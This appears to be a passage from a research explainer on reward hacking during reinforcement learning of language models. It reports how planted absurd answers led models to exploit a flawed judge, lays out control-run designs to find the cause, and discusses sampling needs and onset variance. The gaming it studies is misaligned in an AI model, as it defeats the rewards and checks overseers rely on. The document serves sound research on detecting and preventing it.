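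Exploitation appeared in all three runs with absurd answers in the data, but in none of the three matching control runs, which used the same fine-tuning examples with none replaced. If the absurd answers made no difference, a split this clean would occur one time in 20. The controls show that without those answers the model wouldn't have found the exploits within 300 training steps, though it might in a longer run. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 answers had matched any of the 14 kinds.

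Exposure predicts only which exploit appears first. Further tests included two absurd answers in the data, one that the model produced more often and another that the judge accepted more readily. In three of the four runs where the more frequent answer spread first, the other had replaced it by step 300. A developer who stops a test when the first exploit appears could therefore miss the one that would eventually dominate.

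### The control runs

To tell the three explanations apart, a developer needs to apply the same reinforcement learning to several versions of the same model:

| Training before reinforcement learning | Reward during reinforcement learning | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Flawed | Whether search finds the exploit without the offline stage |
| Offline, original data | Flawed | Whether the exploit appears after offline training |
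| Offline, with exploits replaced by honest examples | Flawed | Whether those examples caused it |
| Offline, original data | Repaired | Whether the exploit spreads without being rewarded |

Suppose hacking becomes common when search follows training on the original data. If it becomes common just as soon without the offline stage, the search would have found the exploit anyway. If it appears only with the original data, and training on that data had already made the exploit more frequent before any search, the data probably taught it. If it appears sooner than it does without the offline stage, even though the exploit had not become more frequent before the search, offline training made the exploit easier to find. The run with a repaired reward separates the effect of the flaw from the effect of further training. *Shallow Beliefs* includes such a control, which uses the same coding problems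 with every known loophole closed.

Measuring the exploit's frequency before the search can take many samples. If none of 3,000 attempts contains an exploit, its true rate is probably below one in 1,000. But even at one in 100,000, a training run with 100,000 attempts has a 63% chance of including at least one. Ruling out that rate with the same confidence takes about 300,000 attempts, three times as many as the run itself. To reduce the number of samples needed, EleutherAI proposed importance sampling, which draws from a distribution in which hacks are common and then corrects for the difference. This is hard to do well because so many different texts count as hacks that the chosen distribution may miss most of them.

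Each version also needs several runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with exploitable rewards and measured the onset of hacking, defined as the point when it first reached half of all attempts. Onset varied between repeated runs with identical settings, and a model that hacked more at the start sometimes reached it later. When five runs were used to estimate the typical onset in five others with the same settings, the estimate was off by 24% on average, so one run with offline training and one without can't show a modest difference in onset.

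Other settings also have to match. Deng and colleagues found that allowing more attempts per problem could make hacking start earlier. They also used a simulator to help choose four problem orderings, which delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orderings.

If each run measures the KL penalty from its own starting point, the penalty for always hacking is smaller for a model that has already learned the exploit than for one that rarely produces it. Using the same reference policy in every run removes this difference.

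Finally, the starting model's earlier training may affect whether gaming appears. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses models without earlier reinforcement learning, because such training could interact with later hacking or mask it. Khalifa and colleagues started from models that other developers had already trained to follow instructions. That training could have contributed even to the exploit that Qwen2.5-3B found without demonstrations.
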